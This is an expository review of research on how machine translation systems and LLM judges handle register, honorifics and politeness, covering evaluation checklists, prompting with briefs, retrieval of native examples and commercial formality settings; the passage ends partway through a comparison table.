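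When given a brief, the small Gemma 3 4B failed outright on 45.5 per cent of the Javanese texts, often by writing Indonesian instead, yet its XCOMET-XL score rose from 0.63 to 0.71.

Haznitrama and Oh compared their checklist results with four scores: CometKiwi, RATE and two that mark individual errors, GEMBA-MQM and MQM-APE. When the outputs of ten translation systems were pooled, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. Within individual systems, the correlations were weaker for better systems and close to zero for the two strongest. With about 5,600 translations per system, chance cannot explain this pattern. The pooled correlations are higher because standard scores easily distinguish a weak system's garbled sentences from a strong system's correct ones.

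Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a strong system's translations differ little in accuracy, so a standard score has little to detect. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing which outputs to check. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations with CometKiwi scores in the top quarter, 10.7 per cent met no more than 60 per cent of their checklist, while 62 per cent of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90 per cent.

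In 131 of 6,000 cases, a translation met half its checklist or less even though its CometKiwi score was in the top quarter and neither GEMBA-MQM nor MQM-APE found an error. All the scores except CometKiwi used the same model as the checklist judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model evidently could mark a translation down when prompted about social fit and pass it when prompted to find errors.

Haznitrama and Oh describe four of these errors. In Korean, a superior used deferential endings with a subordinate. In Arabic, two friends spoke formally, and the translation used masculine forms for a woman. In Bengali, a vulnerable guest was addressed with an informal pronoun. In Indonesian, a refusal stayed as blunt as its Bengali source. The first two translations are too formal and the last two too casual, so they don't show a consistent bias in either direction. The researchers chose the examples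 to illustrate different mechanisms, so the examples don't show which mechanisms are common.

### Building and scoring the checklist

The scenarios come from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each of the six language pairs, Haznitrama and Oh selected 500 lines they expected to be difficult, giving extra weight to features such as Korean honorifics. They used each line in both directions and removed offensive or private material, which left 5,624 scenarios.

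Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the neighbouring lines and described the setting, the speakers' relationship and the purpose of the line. It also had to state the speech act and whether anyone's face was at stake, and list two or three ways a translation could fail in the target culture. It used this analysis to write the questions, in three layers. The examples below apply the scheme to an emailed request to a German supervisor for a report by Friday.

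| Layer | What the items cover | Example | Items per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Facts, names, quantities | Does the translation keep the Friday deadline? | 2.9 |
| Intent | Speech act, tone, naturalness | Does it still sound like a request and not an order? | 6.2 |
| Social fit | Register, honorifics, face | Does it address the supervisor as *Sie*? | 7.1 |

Each of the ten systems translated the line, and a small model playing the listener replied to the translation. The judge, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the context, source, translation and reply, and answered each question with a short reason. The pass rate for a scenario *s* is

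*pₛ* = items met / items in the checklist

which gives 2/23, or 0.09, for the Korean line at the start. A system's score is the average of *pₛ* over all 5,624 scenarios.

The average gives more weight to layers with more items. The instructions to Gemini required at least as many items on social fit as on intent, and at least as many on intent as on meaning. Suppose a checklist has 3 items on meaning, 6 on intent and 7 on social fit. A translation that fails only the social-fit items scores 9/16, or 56 per cent. One that fails only the meaning items scores 13/16, or 81 per cent, though most readers would think it worse. The items also overlap, so one cold verb ending can cause a translation to fail several of them. Separate scores for each layer are therefore more informative than the total.

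### Results by layer

All ten systems scored lower on intent than on meaning, and lower still on social fit. The table shows the size of this decline averaged across the systems, with similar items grouped so that each kind of question counts equally.

| Translations into | Arabic | Bengali | Indonesian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 69.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Intent | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
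| Social fit | 51.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

Korean had the steepest fall, nearly 28 points, with particular trouble over endings that mark emotion. In Arabic, casual register was a weak spot.

The seven language models received the context of the conversation and notes on both cultures, so their figures measure the failures that remained with that information, not their defaults. Google Translate and the two other dedicated systems received only the text, so the cold Korean line is a fair example of a default. This difference in input makes any comparison between the two groups unfair.

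Pass rates depend heavily on how the checklist is written. For longer conversations, Haznitrama and Oh used a different procedure, which produced about 5.5 items per turn instead of 16. In a small trial, the same opening turns scored 22 to 24 points higher under that procedure than under the original. A pass rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same checklist.

Social fit does not always score lowest. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) used human raters instead of a model judge. Five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated English marketing emails translated by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a scale from 0 to 3. Suitability for the audience averaged 2.02 and faithfulness to the content 1.79, and suitability scored higher for all seven models. The emails were full of puns and idioms, which are hard to translate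 faithfully, while advertising has a familiar style that models can easily imitate. In subtitles selected for their honorifics, social fit is harder to achieve than faithfulness.

### Checking the judge against people

Eleven native speakers of the four target languages answered a sample of the checklist questions without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with Gemini 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Haznitrama and Oh then used the agreement rates for each kind of question to estimate the pass rates people would have given the whole set.

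| | Agreement on meaning | On intent | On social fit | Judge's pass rate | Adjusted to human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.5% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Bengali | 84.4% | 69.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Indonesian | 75.9% | 69.2% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 83.8% |
| Korean | 72.5% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 80.0% |

Outside Arabic, the judge was much stricter than the native speakers. The adjustment was smallest for meaning in every language, so scores probably drop less from meaning to social fit than the judge's answers suggest. The native speakers may also have been too lenient, because they never saw the source text and could not tell what a translation had lost.

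Gemini agreed with people on 70 to 76 per cent of the sampled questions in those three languages, but always answering yes would have produced higher agreement, because people answered yes to about 80 per cent of them. This comparison somewhat understates Gemini's performance, because the researchers sampled its yes and no answers separately, which gave its disputed noes extra weight. The native speakers agreed with one another only 69 to 77 per cent of the time, so no judge could have agreed with them much more often.

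Korean is an exception to the pattern, because annotators agree more on social fit than on meaning. They can judge speech levels from the verb endings without seeing the source, so a tester can check the endings instead of sending those items to the judge.

Haznitrama and Oh also tested whether judges followed the wording of the questions. They reversed the expected answer, a change like turning "Does it use polite endings?" into "Does it fail to use polite endings?" Gemini's accuracy fell by 6.1 points and GPT-5.4's by 23.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 96.6 to 38.6 per cent, which suggests a tendency to answer yes. A checklist on which yes always means success would not reveal this tendency, so testers should include some reversed items.

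### Judges that share a maker with the system

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, graded the answers and was one of the ten systems, with a pass rate of 89.8 per cent. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) describe a test for favouritism in this kind of yes-or-no grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They take only the items that a response really fails and measure the share that the judge passes anyway. They then divide the share for the judge's own responses by the share for responses from unrelated models. A result of 1 means no favouritism.

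On medical conversations, GPT-5 (1.54) and Gemma 3 27B (1.10) favoured their own outputs, while Llama 4 Maverick (0.71) marked its own outputs down. Favouritism was stronger on items about communication than on items about accuracy, which is a problem for tests of tone. In another test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the favouritism but did not remove it.

Haznitrama and Oh compared Gemini's scores for its own translations with those of two outside judges. Gemini's scores were 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.3's and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and the researchers concluded that its scoring does not favour its own translations. The same test leaves room for doubt, because Gemini's scores for translations by two weaker systems were 10 to 22 points below the outside judges' scores. Relative to those judges, Gemini scored its own translations more generously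 than the weaker systems' translations.

That may not be bias, since a strict judge finds more to object to in weak translations, and DeepSeek is a poor baseline because it tends to answer yes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was one of the weaker systems, so Google's models did not benefit in general. Settling whether there is bias would require the ratio that Pombal and colleagues use, with native speakers deciding which items each translation actually fails.

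Estimates of judges' self-preference vary widely across other translation studies. In *M-GATE* (2026), three judges scored models from their own maker an average of only 0.025 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale, and most of that effect came from the Google judge. But they were comparing the meaning of English sentences, which leaves less room for taste. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports a gap of 1.9 to 6.8 points between two judges of the same translations and calls it self-preference, but a judge that scores all translations generously would produce the same gap. Adding three examples to a judge's prompt also changed its scores so much that the old and new scores correlated at only 0.47.

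The study by Merx and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, even though Google made both Gemma and the judge. It mainly compares two translations by the same model, so any bias toward Gemma should raise both scores.

### Judges that share the default

Even a judge that is free of favouritism can prefer the phrasing a tester wants it to catch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages, each containing a text written by a person and a version that had been machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o slightly preferred the machine version in languages with plenty of training text, and preferred it much more strongly in those with little. Judges tended to choose the machine version when it was easier to predict and when its internal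 representation was closer to English.

Who writes the checklist matters even more. Suppose Gemini wrongly treated *hapsyo* as required between Korean colleagues of the same age. It would write a question that checks for *hapsyo*, use *hapsyo* as the translator and approve it as the judge. A second judge would not reveal the mistake, because both would be answering the same question. The native speakers rated how worthwhile the questions were, with averages from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5, but a worthwhile question can still assume the wrong answer.

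Native speakers should therefore write or correct the items for at least a sample of scenarios. A tester can also try the checklist on natural language by translating lines from Korean films into Indonesian, treating the translation as the source, and scoring the original Korean dialogue as if a system had produced it. If the original lines fail half of the items on social fit, the checklist is wrong about Korean.

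## Finding out whether context removes the default

A model may address a manager as *du* because it lacks information about the reader, lacks knowledge of the norm, or has both but does not use them when it translates. More context helps in the first case. The second calls for training or an explicit instruction, and the third for a prompt that makes the model consider the reader before it translates.

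### Five prompts that separate the explanations

A tester can translate the same messages under five prompts, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Prompt | Likely cause of errors that disappear at this step |
|---|---|
| 1. The message alone | – |
| 2. Add the rest of the conversation | The message lacked the information |
| 3. Have the model describe the reader and setting before translating | The model had the information but did not use it |
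| 4. Add a fact, such as "The reader is the writer's manager" | The conversation lacked the information too |
| 5. Add an instruction to use *Sie* | The model did not know the norm |

Suppose the model wrongly uses *du* in 60 of 100 emails to managers under the first prompt. The conversation corrects 12 of them, the model's own description another 30, the added fact 9 and the instruction 7. Thirty of the errors came from information the model had but did not use, 21 (the 12 and the 9) from missing information, and 7 because the model had not learned the norm. In the remaining two emails, the model failed to produce the right form even when instructed to.

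The tester should read the descriptions from the third step to check whether the model misread the conversation, for example by calling the manager "a colleague". The test also needs some emails to friends, since a prompt that made every email formal would correct all 60 errors but make the emails to friends too formal. The fourth prompt must not mention tone, or its effect will be as hard to interpret as the effect of the audience prompt in the Japanese email study.

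### What a brief adds

No study has run all five prompts, but Merx and colleagues tested prompts similar to most of them. They translated 504 English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a brief. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the briefs from the dataset's notes on each text's domain, register and context, and the researchers revised them. The table shows the average adaptedness rating, out of 100, across the five languages.

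| | Without a brief | With a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 95.6 |

The gain from a brief increases between the 4B and 12B models, then stays between 9 and 11 points. Merx and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more therefore holds only for that first increase in size. GPT-5.4 without a brief scored slightly below Gemma 4 31B, so a more capable model does not necessarily have a better default.

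The gains were largest for informal text. With Gemma 3 27B, a brief added 16.5 points in conversation and 14.8 in social media comments, but only 4.0 in miscellaneous web text and 2.5 in how-to articles. How-to articles gained little because the default already suited them. Without a brief, the 12B model scored 66.0 on conversation and 81.8 on how-to articles. With one, it scored 84.0 and 86.1, which nearly closed the gap. News also changed little in a second test set, where the 27B model's scores moved by between −1.1 and +2.2 points.

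Across the more than 50 languages in the second test set, the average gain was 16.9 points. Arabic and Japanese, which build social distinctions into their grammar or forms of address, gained 20 to 28 points, compared with 13 to 16 for French, Italian and Dutch. Merx and colleagues write that languages with very little training text, such as Gujarati and Zulu, benefit little, but in their results table Gujarati gained 17.8 points and Zulu 14.2, compared with 14.0 for French.

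The grading favors translations made with the brief in all these comparisons, because the judge scored every translation against the brief, and many briefs specified a tone. A translation made without the brief could be a sensible reading of an ambiguous sentence and still lose points for missing a tone the model had not been told to use. Some of the improvement therefore comes from following an instruction, and the totals alone do not show whether the models had lacked information or knowledge of the norm.

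### Describing the situation or naming the tone

Merx and colleagues split the briefs in two to find out which part produces the gain. One half described the situation, for example as a conversation between two female friends. The other gave a direction, such as to use casual language. The table shows how much of the full brief's gain each half produced with Gemma 3 27B.

| | Situation only | Direction only |
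|---|---|---|
| French | 69% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 86% | 82% |
| Ukrainian | 76% | 61% |
| Khmer | 46% | 51% |
| Javanese | 42% | 79% |

In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, a description of the situation worked at least as well as an instruction about tone. When told that two friends were chatting, the model wrote casually without being told to, so it had learned the norm and had lacked information about the situation. In Javanese, which has an elaborate system of speech levels, the model did better when told which tone to use than when it had to infer it from the situation, which suggests that it had not fully learned the norm. The difference was only 2.7 points of adaptedness, but in the other four languages the description and the instruction scored within a point of each other.

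A test on CoCoA-MT, the set of paired formal and informal translations, produced a similar result for forms of address without relying on a model judge. Averaged over eight languages, Gemma 3 27B used the intended form in 95.0 per cent of labelled outputs when the prompt named the register and 93.1 per cent when it only described a social situation, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

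Merx and colleagues reached 93.1 per cent only after replacing the online forum situation, in which German, Spanish and Italian outputs had stayed informal. Japanese scored lowest, at 84.8 per cent, and the labelling program could classify only a minority of the Japanese outputs. Still, for choices like *du* and *Sie* in widely used languages, not knowing the norm looks like a minor cause.

### One paragraph, used in two ways

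People rarely brief a translation tool, but the surrounding sentences usually show who is speaking. Merx and colleagues supplied this context either by including the whole paragraph in the prompt and marking one sentence for translation, or by numbering the sentences and asking for translations of all of them.

They then gave the model the same paragraph and asked it to write its own brief, stating the setting, audience and tone. The model translated the sentence using that brief instead of the curated one. The table shows the change in adaptedness compared with translating the sentence alone.

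| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, one sentence marked | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Paragraph, all sentences translated | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Brief written by the model | +6.5 | +8.2 |
| Curated brief | +9.1 | +10.2 |

Giving the models the raw paragraph barely helped, and in one case it made the results worse. Briefs that the models wrote from the paragraph recovered 71 per cent of the curated brief's gain for Gemma 3 and 80 per cent for Gemma 4. The paragraph therefore contained most of the information, and the models could work out a suitable tone from it, but they did not do so when they translated directly.

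Gemma 4's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Merx and colleagues found that the model tended to draft a translation immediately and then reason about individual words, without first considering the audience.

Gemma 4's 10.2-point gain splits roughly into three parts. The numbered paragraph added 1.5 points, and turning that paragraph into a brief added another 6.7. The curated brief, which drew on notes about the text that were not in the paragraph and came from a better drafting process, added the last 2.0.

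The result held up on longer documents. In the second test set, giving Gemma 3 the whole document with one sentence marked lowered adaptedness by 10.6 points, while briefs it wrote itself produced 74 per cent of the gain from curated briefs. GPT-5.4 did better with raw paragraphs, gaining 2.9 points on average and about 6 in Javanese, but it gained 10.4 from curated briefs. Nobody tested it with briefs of its own.

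Two missing controls limit what this experiment can establish. The prompt for writing a brief included an instruction to think about tone, but the paragraph prompts did not, so a raw paragraph plus the words "match the tone" might have worked nearly as well. The researchers also didn't have the model write a brief from the sentence alone, although a message like "omg thank you SO much" is clearly casual without a paragraph of context. These controls would show how much the paragraph contributed, but they would not change the finding that the models had left usable information unused.

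A brief the model writes itself can also lose information. In another test, the only clue to a person's gender was in the previous sentence. Gemma 3 27B chose the right gender in 47.0 per cent of cases with only the sentence to be translated, 67.5 per cent with the raw paragraph, 60.7 per cent with its own brief and 72.9 per cent with a curated instruction. A brief about setting, audience and tone can easily omit a fact about one person. Giving the model both the brief and the paragraph would make sense, though Merx and colleagues did not try this.

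### Four briefs for difficult dialogue

Haznitrama and Oh had seven models each translate about 1,090 difficult lines of film and television dialogue under four briefs. The first asked for a direct, literal translation without context. The second added a description of the conversation. The third replaced the literal instruction with a specification of things such as purpose, audience and register, based on the work of Kayano and Sugawara. The fourth added notes on the two languages and cultures and encouraged freer translation. The table shows the percentage of checklist items that the translations met.

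| | All seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 36.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 25.9 |
| Literal with context | 40.3 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 28.7 |
| Specification | 49.0 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 28.1 |
| With cultural notes | 51.3 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 30.2 |

Overall, context added 3.9 points, the specification 8.7 and the cultural notes 2.3. Both literal briefs told the models not to adapt tone or register, so part of the specification's gain must come from lifting that ban. The gain is therefore not clear further evidence that the models had information they were not using, even though the specification contained no new facts about the conversation. Because of the ban, 36.4 per cent does not measure the models' default either. Measuring that would require a prompt that simply asked for a translation. The briefs also grew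 longer at each step, and Haznitrama and Oh did not test a long brief without the added content.

The cultural notes helped the strongest models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11.1 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 7.8, while the small Tiny Aya gained 2.1. A model seems to need considerable ability to apply such notes, since weaker models should have gained more if the notes mainly filled gaps in knowledge.

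Another explanation is that Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same kind of notes when it wrote the checklists. A translator with those notes could match the checklists better without sounding better to a Korean viewer.

Two models did worse with the notes than with the specification alone. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell from 55.1 to 45.9 per cent. Haznitrama and Oh had chosen some of the hardest lines because Flash Lite had failed on them, so the selection accounts for part of its drop.

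The benefit also depended on the target language. Between the first brief and the fourth, scores rose from 32.1 to 52.4 per cent in Korean but only from 24.4 to 33.9 per cent in Arabic.

### RASTA: showing the model native examples

A prompt can include examples of the right tone instead of describing it. Havaldar and colleagues do this with Retrieval-Augmented Stylistic Alignment (RASTA), which searches for texts by native writers that match the source's level of politeness, formality or intimacy.

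The search uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. To translate a polite English message into Japanese, RASTA first averages the embeddings of three groups: polite English texts (*e*), polite texts by Japanese writers (*n*), and Japanese translations of the polite English texts (*t*). It then computes

*v* = (*n* − *e*) − (*t* − *e*) = *n* − *t*

The English average cancels out, leaving the difference between polite Japanese written by people and the model's polite Japanese translations. If each embedding had only two numbers, with *n* = (4, 3) and *t* = (3, 1), then *v* would be (1, 2). RASTA adds *v* to the embedding of the new message, so a message at (2, 2) moves to (3, 4). It then finds the five Japanese texts whose embeddings are closest in direction to the result and puts them in the prompt as examples. The prompt also includes the source's style score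 and an instruction to match it in the translation.

Havaldar and colleagues compared RASTA with a plain translation request and with a prompt that told GPT-4 that literal translation can change the style and asked it to preserve the style. The table shows the average style alignment scores.

| | Plain request | Request to preserve style | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
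| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The request to preserve style produced between 41 and 80 per cent of RASTA's gain, although it supplied no facts about the writer or reader. GPT-4 could evidently detect more of the source's style than its plain translations conveyed, so here too it had information that it did not use.

The rest of the gain could come from the score in the prompt or from the native examples, which may teach the model how Japanese writers express a given level of politeness. Testing a version with the score but no examples would separate the two effects. From English into Japanese, the hardest pair for politeness, alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.71.

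Bilingual readers preferred RASTA to the request to preserve style by a small margin. There were six comparisons of 30 texts, each judged by three annotators. The majority favoured RASTA for 61 per cent of the politeness texts and 63 per cent of the formality texts. With 90 texts for each style, the 95 per cent intervals are 51 to 71 per cent for politeness and 53 to 73 per cent for formality.

Agreement between the annotators was also low, with average correlations of 0.17 for politeness and 0.25 for formality. Their instructions said that a translation preserving politeness might contain new or modified information, which may have made them more tolerant of changes in content.

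That tolerance matters because a model can copy details from the examples into the translation. When Havaldar and colleagues used RASTA with the smaller Llama 3.2 11B, the model often added information from the examples that was not in the source. Its average translation quality score on the formality texts fell from 92.7 to 73.1 out of 100, while GPT-4's fell by less than half a point.

### When a brief does harm or little good

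Longer prompts can make a small model fail to translate more often. Gemma 3 4B failed on 7.0 per cent of the Javanese sentences without a brief and 45.5 per cent with one. Some of the failures were replies to the text instead of translations. In Ukrainian, failures rose from 2.6 to 16.5 per cent. When the Javanese translation did not fail, the brief raised adaptedness by 14.7 points, so the model could adapt its tone but could not reliably translate while doing so.

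Briefs also hurt the 4B model in a widely used language, cutting its French adaptedness by 49.7 points in the second test set. Model size is not the only factor, since a Qwen 3.5 model of the same size had almost no failures in Indonesian with or without a brief.

Merx and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the 4B model on translations that the 27B model had made with briefs. Javanese failures fell to 4.0 per cent. Training on Ukrainian alone reduced them to 7.6 per cent, which suggests the model mainly learned to follow a brief while translating, whatever the language. The retrained model's translations were still poor, though. With a brief, it scored 50.4 for adaptedness in Javanese, compared with 84.4 for the 27B model.

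Extra instructions also had mixed effects on Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Fong and Hayashi. For business dialogues translated from English into Japanese, the share of usable outputs fell from 92 per cent with the basic prompt to 72 per cent with prompts that mentioned formality or culture. For casual dialogues, it rose from 70 per cent to between 81 and 88 per cent. The mix of errors hardly changed across prompts, and unnatural style remained the most common error.

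Even among models large enough to handle a brief, some languages still end up with worse translations than others. Comparing gains alone obscures this, because French starts near the top of the scale and has little room to improve. The next table therefore shows the share of the gap to 100 that each model closed when it received a brief.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Distance covered | Gemma 4 31B | Distance covered |
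|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.0 to 98.3 | 85% | 89.1 to 99.0 | 91% |
| Indonesian | 83.4 to 98.6 | 92% | 82.8 to 98.8 | 93% |
| Ukrainian | 90.7 to 96.9 | 67% | 92.9 to 98.7 | 82% |
| Khmer | 72.3 to 80.2 | 29% | 84.2 to 94.8 | 67% |
| Javanese | 77.2 to 84.4 | 32% | 87.0 to 95.9 | 68% |

Khmer and Javanese scored far below the other languages with Gemma 3, but the gap was much smaller with Gemma 4, so it was partly due to the older model's limitations. The Khmer scores are somewhat uncertain because the judge was least reliable for that language.

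### Formality settings in commercial translators

Many commercial translation systems have a formality setting. It works like the last of the five prompts, because the user chooses the form and the system does not have to infer who is speaking to whom.

The translation company DeepL calls its default setting "Automatic". It detects how formal the source text is and matches that in the translation, while the formal and informal settings override the source's formality. Automatic detection can't identify the relationship between writer and reader when the English doesn't show it. For example, "Could you send me the report by Friday?" is equally formal whether it goes to a friend or a supervisor. According to DeepL's help page, the setting determines "the pronouns and related words", so it may leave the directness of a request unchanged.

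In Japanese, the choice is between a polite and a plain tone. DeepL notes that the plain tone suits academic papers and news articles as well as chats with friends, so choosing it does not guarantee a casual translation.

Developers who connect their own software to the service have more options. DeepL's *Translate Text* describes a context field, which influences the translation without appearing in it, and up to ten custom instructions of 300 characters each. Custom instructions work for Korean, which the formality setting does not cover. The system translates each text in a request independently, so an email split into paragraphs could come back with *Sie* in one and *du* in the next unless the developer specifies which form to use.

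Amazon introduced its formality setting in February 2022 for six languages, and the list now includes Korean. By default, the system does not control formality, according to AWS's *Amazon Translate now supports formality customization* (2022). The formal and informal options apply to every sentence. AWS's *Setting formality in Amazon Translate* warns that the system ignores the setting for languages that do not support it, whereas DeepL's equivalent returns an error unless the developer has allowed a fallback. Developers using Amazon's service should check the response field that lists the applied settings, because the translation may look normal even when the setting was ignored.

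Microsoft's Azure Translator uses a dedicated translation system by default, but customers can choose a language model such as GPT-5.4 instead (Microsoft, 2026). With a language model, they can request a formal, informal or neutral tone and supply up to five reference translations to influence style and terminology (Microsoft, 2026). The reference translations resemble RASTA's examples, except that the customer has to find them. German has no neutral word for "you", so a customer who selects the neutral tone needs to check which form the system uses.

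The website builder Webflow has a formality setting that affects vocabulary, sentence structure and directness as well as forms of address, according to its *Target language settings for translations*. Because one setting controls all of these, it is hard to ask for a message that is formal but direct. For Japanese and Korean, which have more than two levels of formality, Webflow uses the closest available option.

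These descriptions explain what the settings are meant to do, not how often they work. A tester can check this by translating the same 200 messages with the default and with each setting, and counting the forms of address. Native speakers should then compare the formal and informal versions of some requests. If only the pronouns and verb endings differ, the setting has changed the form of address but not the rest of the default.

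## What the errors cost, and how far a translation should adapt

A formality setting helps only senders who know which form the reader expects, and most senders cannot check the result. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97 per cent of people who use machine translation are not professional translators. When an American emails a German manager through machine translation, each sees only the version in their own language. If the German version uses the informal *du*, the manager may think the American presumptuous, and neither has any reason to suspect the software.

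Translating the German back into English, a common check, would not reveal the problem, because *du* and *Sie* both become "you". It might even falsely reassure the sender. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which seeing a back-translation made people more confident in a translation but did not improve the text they produced.

### Who gets the blame

Lim and colleagues had American readers rate emails for clarity and politeness, and also rate the senders on qualities such as competence. On a scale from 1 to 7, native English speakers averaged 4.86 as senders. Native Chinese speakers averaged 4.60 when they wrote in English, but 4.10 when they wrote in Chinese and Bing translated the email. One group of students wrote all the Chinese speakers' emails, so differences between the writers are unlikely to explain the drop. Poor clarity probably explains some of it.

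Readers judged politeness more accurately when they knew something about the writer. Without that information, they rated the translated emails 1.05 points less polite than the writers had intended. The gap was 0.26 when they knew the writer was not a native speaker, and 0.43 when they also knew software had translated the email. The last two gaps did not differ significantly, so mentioning the software brought no further benefit.

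In an earlier experiment that Lim and colleagues cite, people chatting with a partner blamed that partner less for misunderstandings if they had been told that software was translating. But disclosure can also put readers off. In another study that Lim and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of participants read none of the machine-translated reviews of a tour. Revealing a sender's background is also risky, because employers called back fewer job applicants with foreign-sounding names.

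Recipients may also think less of a sender for using AI at all. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study of 1,100 professionals, which found that AI tools can make managers' emails more professional but that regular use can undermine employees' trust. That study was about help with writing, and recipients may be more forgiving of translation, where the sender more obviously needs help.

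### Measured harm and assumed harm

Carpuat and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,520 UK public service professionals, 33 per cent of whom had used machine translation at work. Most of this use was in health and social care, and some was in legal, emergency and police services. Formal training was uncommon, and many people used their own devices and public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

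These figures show how many people could make a harmful mistake, not how many have. The clinical dangers that Carpuat and colleagues describe come mainly from errors of meaning, for example in the instructions patients take home from an emergency department. A patient who receives an accurate but cold message might also ask fewer questions or not come back, but this is an assumption. Carpuat and colleagues say that cultural differences in how people communicate in health care need much more research.

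Claims about workplaces also go beyond the measurements. Tenzer and colleagues warn that Japanese managers may lose face and authority if Western employees keep addressing them too informally, but they acknowledge that their survey did not measure real behaviour. A field experiment could record how quickly real recipients reply, how often they ask for clarification and whether they grant the request.

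### An experiment on writing suggestions

A default might also change how people write. The clearest evidence is an English-language experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

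The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write without help. The other 36 Indians and 29 Americans received suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever they paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
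| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, leave emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The similarity score compares numerical representations of two texts on the same topic, with a maximum of 1. The email result matters most here, because a request for leave doesn't mention things like biryani or Diwali that would reveal the writer's country. Indians wrote 55 per cent of the emails in the group with suggestions, so a program that always answered "India" would have done almost as well. That group had only 65 emails and the other had 53, so both percentages are imprecise.

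Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers in each country with unassisted writers in the other. The suggestions made Indian texts more like unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts more like unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the difference between them could partly be because the Indians took more of their text from the model (53 per cent, against 42). The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people.

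Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indian writers towards Western styles. The food and festival suggestions support this, since the model always suggested pizza or sushi first when Indians wrote about food, and Christmas first when they wrote about festivals. The email suggestions are weaker evidence. The most common ones included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which sound like formal email anywhere, so Indians and Americans may both have moved towards the model's own template. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that Western-biased suggestions could encourage a direct, informal tone and cause conflict with superiors, but they didn't measure tone or superiors' reactions.

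The result carries over to translation only partly. These writers could read every suggestion, and they rejected 88 per cent of them. Someone who can't read Japanese accepts every word of a Japanese translation, so the model's default reaches the recipient unchanged. For the same reason, the sender can't pick up new habits from the translation. Any lasting influence would be on people who edit machine drafts in a language they know, or on readers who see so many translations that the style starts to seem normal. The Japanese employees in the study by Sakai and colleagues belong to the first group. They softened less when they edited drafts translated from English, but their unaided writing may not have changed.

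### Two standards for the same email

Calling a translation too casual assumes a standard, such as keeping the style of the source or meeting the expectations of the translation's readers.

*Functional equivalence*, a version of the reader's standard, requires a translation to have the social effect the sender intended. Lim and colleagues give the example of a Chinese invitation that literally means "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" It is polite in Chinese but may sound demanding in English. A functionally equivalent translation might be "Do come and eat with us, we'd love to have you."

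*Skopos theory*, which the German scholar Hans Vermeer developed from the late 1970s, judges a translation by its purpose (*skopos* is Greek for "aim"). That purpose can differ from the source's. A lawyer who wants to use a rude email as evidence needs a translation that is just as rude, while an engineer who has to fix the problem it describes may need only the facts.

Carpuat and colleagues describe a similar split over the ethics of translation. Some scholars insist that a translator preserve the precise meaning and form of the original in all circumstances. Others hold that a translator should follow the client's instructions, even if this means changing the text.

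Suppose Sam Miller, who works at a company's American headquarters, writes casually to everyone to show that he sees them as equals. He emails Anna Weber, a department head in Germany who expects *Sie* from people she hasn't met: "Hey Anna, quick one: can you send me the report by Friday? Cheers, Sam".

| Translation | Keeps Sam's style? | Meets Weber's expectations? |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Anna, kurze Frage: Kannst du mir bis Freitag den Bericht schicken? Danke, Sam | Yes | No |
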